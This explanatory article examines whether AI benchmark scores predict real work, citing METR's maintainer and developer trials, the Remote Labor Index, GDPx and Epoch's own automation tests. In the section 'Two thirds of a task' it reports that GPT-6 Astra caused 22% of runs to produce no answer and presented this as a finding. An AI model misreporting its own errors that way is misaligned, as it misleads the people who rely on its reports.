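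The approach works best where a computer can easily check an answer, as in mathematics and some parts of computer science. First Proof needed thirty experts for two days to grade the answers to ten problems, because the answers were written in ordinary language. Even experts may disagree about an answer on medical treatment or business strategy, and the results of following it can take years to appear.

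## Do scores predict work outside the test?

People usually read benchmark scores to judge how systems will do on work outside the benchmark, such as which of two systems will fix more bugs in the reader's own software. The most convincing check on a score is to compare it with the system's results on that work. A score can predict those results even if nobody agrees on what ability the benchmark measures, as with the employer's block test. But the prediction can be wrong even when the system didn't cheat, because the job may require something the test left out.

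A score can predict how systems rank without predicting how well they perform, as with the new ImageNet photographs. For example, three systems might score 90%, 80% and 70% on a programming benchmark and then finish 30%, 20% and 10% of the jobs in a company's backlog. The ranking is the same, but each score is 60 points higher than the share of jobs finished. The company could use these scores to choose a system, but not to decide how many programmers to hire.

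### Would the project accept the code?

SWE-bench Verified relies on automatic tests, but in open-source projects, maintainers read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it. In a study published in March, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark to review 296 AI-written patches, which came from five models and covered 95 tasks. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

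They also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Some rejections are evidently a matter of taste, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which would raise a rate of 34% to 50%. After this correction, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the correction, the gap was 35 points.

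Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code, while others worked but ignored the project's standards. The models had only one attempt, but a human programmer can usually revise a patch after getting comments. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models could do, and thinks better prompting might close much of it.

The scores were a rough guide to progress between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the automatic tests on 30 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, and acceptance by maintainers also rose a lot. Claude Opus 4 then passed on 60, but acceptance hardly moved because many of the extra patches were badly written. GPT-5 passed on 61, though METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. Companies have since replaced all five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and maintainers might accept more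 of the code that current models write.

### Programmers with and without AI

Many programmers work alongside a model instead of leaving it to work alone. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure how much this helps. According to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers did 246 tasks in projects where they averaged five years' experience. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, both long superseded.

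The leading models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. Yet the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), so anyone who expected time savings based on the benchmark scores would have been wrong.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for ten developers from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so neither result rules out no effect.

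The true savings were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) re-analysed the data and found a speedup of 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers held back mostly such tasks, the trial missed some of the largest savings.

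### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can do jobs that clients have already paid freelancers to do. It consists of 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, and Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts their value at more than $140,000. Human judges compare each result with the freelancer's and count it as a success if a client would find it at least as good.

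The best agent managed 2.5% of the projects when the test came out in October 2025. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026), a Dutch news report, gives the ranking of 10 November 2026:

| Model | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
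| Gemini 4 Argon | 17.1% |

The last four models also appear in Epoch's Capabilities Index. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied for first place, above Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, which were also tied. The same pair scored highest on the freelance projects. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a random order would put that pair on top one time in six, and each of the four scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Epoch also collects the results of the Remote Labor Index, so the two rankings may not be independent.

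An experiment with an AI judge shows that an automatic score can rank AI systems correctly but misstate their success rates. In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* described an agent that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept them. Its makers adjusted it until it agreed with human judges on the overall success rate of four earlier models, roughly 3%, and then tried it on two newer models.

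| Model | Success rate according to people | According to the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but overstated the success of the new ones by a factor of two to three. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was malformed. Noticing this requires opening the 3D model in design software, which AI agents still do badly.

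The freelance projects also test the assumption behind METR's time horizon that tasks become harder for AI as they take people longer. That assumption has worked for software, but the success rate on these projects didn't fall as human working time rose. The models couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a professional, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A time horizon measured on software tasks is therefore a poor guide to which freelance jobs a model can do.

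### Tasks that are easy to mark

Benchmark makers prefer tasks with a clear answer because marking anything else is expensive and unreliable. Human experts who graded work for GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, agreed with each other only 71% of the time, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. The automatic grader's rate of agreement with them was about 5 percentage points lower.

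Medicine has the same problem. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* cites a review of more than 500 studies of clinical AI, in which nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real clinical data. Results can look very different in a hospital. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which seemed accurate when its maker tested it but missed two thirds of cases in use. (The tool was an older kind of predictive model, not a language model.)

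Training can widen the gap between benchmark scores and performance outside the test. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that models improve most on tasks where a program can check the answers, because developers can then reward correct ones automatically. If he is right, benchmarks made of such tasks mostly test the areas where models improve fastest, even if no developer has trained for those benchmarks.

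### Requirements that nobody writes down

The bug reports behind SWE-bench tasks came out of long exchanges between programmers who already knew the project. OpenAI notes that these reports were not meant to be complete assignments. Real work often leaves out information too, and programmers have to find it as part of the job.

Official job descriptions leave out many of the tasks workers do. Market Business News' *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* describes a Stanford project in which researchers interviewed 132 people in six occupations and condensed their accounts into 202 tasks. Of these, 79 had no counterpart in the version of the US government's O*NET database used in the study. A benchmark built from a standard list of job tasks would miss those tasks too.

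GDPval gives a model all the information it needs in the prompt. In OpenAI's latest result, from an internal second version of the test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). In GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November, models have to find the information themselves. One finance task requires them to search about 2,000 files on a mock company takeover. The best model at the time of GDPx's release completed 12% of the work, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

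GDPx's tasks are also longer and harder than GDPval's, so missing information can't fully explain the low scores. GDPx also shows how much a model's rank can depend on the type of work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first across the 11 fields but call it bad at software engineering.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, published by Epoch in February, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test of office work. They expect progress on such tests to correlate with real usefulness. But they think the tasks are so self-contained that even a high score wouldn't mean AI could take over a whole profession.

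### Two thirds of a task

Epoch has also given models its own work to do. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six models on 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded their work against the requirements for an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision.

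The errors could be hard to see in a finished report. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so severely that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented this as a finding about the models under test. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index, met the standard.

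A calculation helps explain how a system can meet most requirements and still complete almost no jobs. Suppose each job has ten requirements, and the system meets each one independently with the same probability.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 69% | 2% |
| 92% | 43% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a job has ten independent requirements, raising a system's success rate on each from 69% to 92% raises the share of jobs it finishes from 2% to 43%, about the same rise as on the Remote Labor Index in the past year. Real requirements aren't independent, so the exact numbers will differ. But a benchmark that gives partial credit can overstate how much work a system will finish, and then understate how quickly that amount grows.

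### When the better average loses more money

An average score usually counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes cost an employer more than others. When a system processes invoices, for example, a misspelt name might cost $10 to correct, while paying a fraudster might cost $5,000.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct invoices | 970 | 940 |
| Small mistakes | 20 | 58 |
| Serious mistakes | 10 | 2 |
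| Score | 97% | 94% |
| Total loss | $50,200 | $10,580 |

System A has the higher score but causes nearly five times the loss. It makes 38 fewer small mistakes than the other system and 8 additional serious ones, so it causes the greater loss whenever a serious mistake causes more than 38/8 = 4.75 times the loss of a small one.

Reporting serious mistakes separately would help, but they are so rare that it is hard to compare how often two systems make them. On a test of 500 invoices, A's expected lead of 3 points is about 2.3 times its standard error. A is expected to make 5 serious mistakes and B 1, a difference of only 1.6 times its standard error. The test is therefore more likely to detect A's higher average than its higher rate of serious mistakes, which is the reason to avoid it.

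The harm a mistake does also depends on whether anyone notices it. The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* points out that rare mistakes remain a problem when they are expensive and hard to spot, even if the average quality is excellent. Some benchmarks now account for this. The legal test Harvey LAB-AA gives an assignment zero if it contains a single material error, such as an invented citation. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passes more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2 under this rule.

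### Is the gap growing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use only easily verified tasks. In their own evaluation, agents had to conduct open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

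That result measures the gap at only one time, so it can't show whether the gap is growing. METR's maintainer study provides some evidence of growth, since benchmark scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance by maintainers. But the standard error was 5.5 points, and when METR kept only the models that were the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1.

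Results on the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects, suggest the opposite. The best success rate has risen sixteenfold in about a year, even though no program can check whether a client would like an advertisement or a floor plan. But freelance projects come with a brief and end with a single delivery, so they are less open-ended than research. The gap may be closing for commissioned work but still be wide for work in which people must first decide what to do.

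### Have results outside the tests risen with scores?

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that a gap in level matters little if work improves as scores rise. Several measures of work have risen along with scores.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Best result on the Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| Time per task with AI, METR's trials | 19% more (early 2025) | 18% less for returning developers (late 2025) |
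| Workers' own estimate of how much AI multiplies the value of their work | 1.3 times (March 2025) | 2 times (March 2026) |

The first two rows support the reply, with reservations. The Remote Labor Index is itself a benchmark, so developers can prepare for it. Part of the early rise in its scores came from better scaffolds. By July, the evaluators were giving agents up to 24 hours per project and having a second agent criticise the work before delivery. In METR's trials, the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap slightly, and only ten of the original 16 developers returned.

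The third row, from a survey that METR (2026) published in May, is weaker evidence. Respondents estimated the 2025 figure from memory, and METR's trial from about the same time measured a slowdown among experienced developers. The survey and the trial don't strictly contradict each other, because the survey asked a different group about value instead of time. But METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. Estimates of time saved can also mislead because AI does some work that nobody would otherwise have paid for, as Epoch AI warns in its estimate of how much engineering effort went into OpenAI's Codex.

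Spending on AI has grown too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes historically fast revenue growth at the leading AI companies and estimates that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to US consumers by early 2026. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelancing platform Upwork, finds that demand for freelance work is shifting as AI use grows and that AI-related projects have larger budgets.

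These figures are strong evidence that the rise in scores reflects some real improvement. They are much less useful for choosing between two models of the same age, because much of the agreement may come from release dates, as with Epoch's correlations between benchmarks.

User reactions provide some informal evidence about models of the same age. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November and scored near the top of many benchmarks. But thezvi reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that most feedback was negative, because the model solves very hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company needs to do more to make its models nice to work with. People who post opinions aren't a random sample of users, but a benchmark with precise instructions would miss the fault they describe.

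A proper comparison would give models of the same age the same large set of real jobs. On the Remote Labor Index, which has 240 projects, Opus 5.5 finished roughly 21% and Fable 5.1 roughly 18%. Evaluators would need about 1,400 projects for a difference of that size to reach twice its standard error.
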